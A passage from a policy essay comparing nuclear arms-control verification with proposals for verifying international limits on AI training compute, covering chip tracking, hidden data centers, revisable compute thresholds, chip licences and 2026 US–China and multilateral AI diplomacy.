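Confidential Computing, a feature some AI chips already have, could help with the second step. Scher and Thiergart explain that it could restrict a chip to running code both sides have approved, without giving either side access to the other's data. One government could then test another's model without obtaining a copy. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

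In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a check that reveals even less, because the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use. The auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. If a chip doesn't reply in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run.

Daley objects that the same data often contains both the evidence of a violation and the company's secrets. As AI gets better at analysing sensor readings, it can detect more violations but also infer more about how a company trains its models. Releasing only a yes-or-no answer limits this leak. One answer a day adds up to 365 bits a year, about as much information as 45 letters of ordinary text.

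But a bare "no" gives inspectors very little to investigate. At Fordow, the IAEA needed more samples, the operator's records and 67 days to assess a few unexpected particles. An AI agreement would need a procedure for releasing more data after an alarm. An operator that had broken the agreement would refuse to release it, and even a compliant one might fear that inspectors would use the alarm as an excuse to search for unrelated information.

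The nuclear precedents are mixed. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, and inspections could also be used for spying. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives more encouraging examples. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the two superpowers even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. These are good precedents for disclosing where data centers are, but weaker ones for letting inspectors near their contents, because knowing a missile's location doesn't let anyone copy it.

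### A limit that has to move

Uranium enriched to 3.67% will be as far from weapons grade in 2030 as it was in 2015, but a fixed limit on computation will allow more capable AI over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. If the limit stayed at 10²⁶, developers could then legally train a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations today.

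Belfield wrote in 2024 that governments intended the 10²⁶ threshold to rise over time, so that it would apply only to a few of the most advanced systems. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that the limit has to fall. The two kinds of rule have different purposes, since a reporting rule picks out the leading models of the day and a ban is meant to keep a particular capability out of reach. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, but their starting limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

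The parties could revise a limit in several ways:

- **A fixed schedule.** The limit falls by an agreed factor each year. If the parties can't agree on a change, it still falls, but the factor might turn out to be badly wrong.
- **A technical body.** Experts propose a new limit, which takes effect unless someone objects. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure like this for technical changes to its annexes, which count as approved if its executive council recommends them and no member objects within 90 days. In an agreement between two countries, either could block every change, and a large training run can finish in 90 days.
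- **Tests of the model.** Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective test. The computation threshold would then only determine which models need testing, so it could be low without banning much. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

A falling schedule that a technical body can correct seems the most workable of these, at least until the tests improve. It wouldn't remove the underlying problem, which *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes this way: laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Baker proposes starting early with an incomplete system that has the authority to expand. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range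 missiles before long-range ones.

### Looking for chips outside the system

Baker recounts that the IAEA's early safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. An AI agreement that put sensors only in known data centers would start with the same gap.

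Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. That figure comes from a single analysis, in which software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

The table shows what a hidden site would look like and how long it would need to complete a training run. It assumes that each H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and is 40% utilized.

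| Chips | Power | Appearance from above | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Much larger cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

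A site small enough for satellites to miss would take years to exceed a limit of 10²⁶, but one that could pass for a hospital from above would need only a month to exceed a limit of 10²⁴. Lowering the limit to keep up with better training methods therefore makes hidden sites harder to rule out, and faster chips have the same effect. The table's figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

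Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violator might not need a large building. But one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors. Belfield contrasts this with the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, which each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agency could register every new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data center.

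The chips that companies have already sold are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to account for most of these, leaving around a million, which would be enough for ten hidden sites with 100,000 chips each.

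*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but a smuggled chip emits nothing distinctive. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. After a gap in monitoring, the IAEA could not work out how many centrifuges Iran had made, and a chip registry that lapsed for a few months could leave the same uncertainty about chip numbers.

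People may be a better source of information than satellites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the closest to ready of all their verification methods, although the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Large sites need repairs every day, so they would be hard to run with only a handful of trusted staff.

### How much time would a warning give?

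The estimated time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb fell from about a year to 12 days. A similar figure for AI is the time a site needs to reach the computation limit once monitoring stops:

t = (L − C) / R

The number of days a site needs to bring a model to the training limit is the computation remaining divided by the computation the site can do in a day. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization can do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so it would reach a limit of 10²⁶ in 29 days if it started from nothing. If the operator had already legally trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it would need only three more days. A model just under the limit gives its owner a head start, much as a stock of reactor-grade uranium does, so an AI agreement might have to restrict such models too.

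This comparison is rough. Weapons-grade uranium is not yet a bomb, and a model that crosses a computation limit is not necessarily dangerous, while one below the limit might be. An AI violation would also be harder to reverse than a nuclear one. The IAEA could measure highly enriched uranium as a plant in Ohio diluted it, but nobody could show that a government had deleted every copy of a model.

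After Iran had the monitor at Natanz removed, inspectors could still measure the uranium. A data center produces nothing comparable to measure, so other governments would have to react to the removal of a sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation and treat it as a sign of something worse. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. That would save time, though it wouldn't guarantee that anyone acted.

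Belfield proposes a more concrete penalty, a ban on importing advanced chips for countries that don't meet the standards of an international AI agency. This might persuade a country that depends on imports, but it would work slowly because chips already installed would keep running. It would do little to influence a country that could make its own chips.

Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run. If the host removed the sensors, the licence would expire and the chips would stop. The licence period would have to be short, because the site above could do at most about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations after that with a seven-day licence, but could complete a whole run of 10²⁶ with a 30-day one.

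The IAEA had no such off switch in Iran, where removing a monitor didn't stop the centrifuges. But few governments would give a rival an off switch for computers that their banks and hospitals might use. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If both countries have to approve each renewal of the chips' permission to run, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing, but if both have to approve a shutdown, the violator can block it. A neutral agency could hold the deciding vote if both countries trusted it with that much power.

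### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some experts think the comparison is a mistake. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the technologies are too different for an agency like the IAEA to work well for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* emphasises that AI is a general-purpose technology. NIPP (2026), a US defence policy institute, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" methods to AI. It argues that countries are competing over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, energy and skilled people, and that arms control was never designed for such competition.

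*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable method for detecting that an AI system will cause harm before it does.

Supporters of the comparison reply that AI hardware may be easier to monitor. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, contrasts nine nuclear powers with a single TSMC and a single ASML. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already managed. That preparation includes still-unfinished methods for protecting secrets, and Baker thinks governments are less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons. Daley borrows only the methods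 of arms control. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, and an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers no such basis.

Enrichment, like AI, has civilian uses, and the JCPOA let Iran continue it, so AI's many uses don't by themselves rule out a similar agreement. A bigger obstacle is that nobody has found a number that separates safe AI models from dangerous ones, comparable to the percentage of uranium-235 that separates reactor fuel from weapons material. The nuclear comparison is therefore useful for counting and tracking chips, but much less useful for deciding what to limit.

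Iran was bombed in June 2025 even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions. Brundage, who wrote during the bombing, supports an IAEA for AI but thinks it could not resolve such conflicts alone.

### What governments had proposed or agreed by December 2026

No government seems to have agreed to put another country's sensors in its AI data centers. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States didn't join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*).

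Later that week, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. They used different terms for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes a White House statement about "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and a Chinese statement about "AI". The difference hardly matters for an incident channel, but an agreement that set limits would need a shared definition.

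US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail before the next summit. The plans include sharing testing methods and sending direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not exactly what it meant. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China. So it was already using access to chips as leverage, but not as a reward for accepting inspections.

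Lawfare lists the IAEA functions that researchers have proposed copying for AI, including safety standards, inspections, emergency response and information-sharing. The United States and China have started with the last two, which don't require either side to open its data centers to inspectors.

Independent checking has made a little more progress inside the United States. On 4 December, the White House announced that US AI companies had committed to setting minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hiring an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). An auditor the companies hire is less independent than the IAEA was in Iran, but it could become the kind of limited first system Baker recommends if the government later authorizes it to inspect the chips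 as well as the models.
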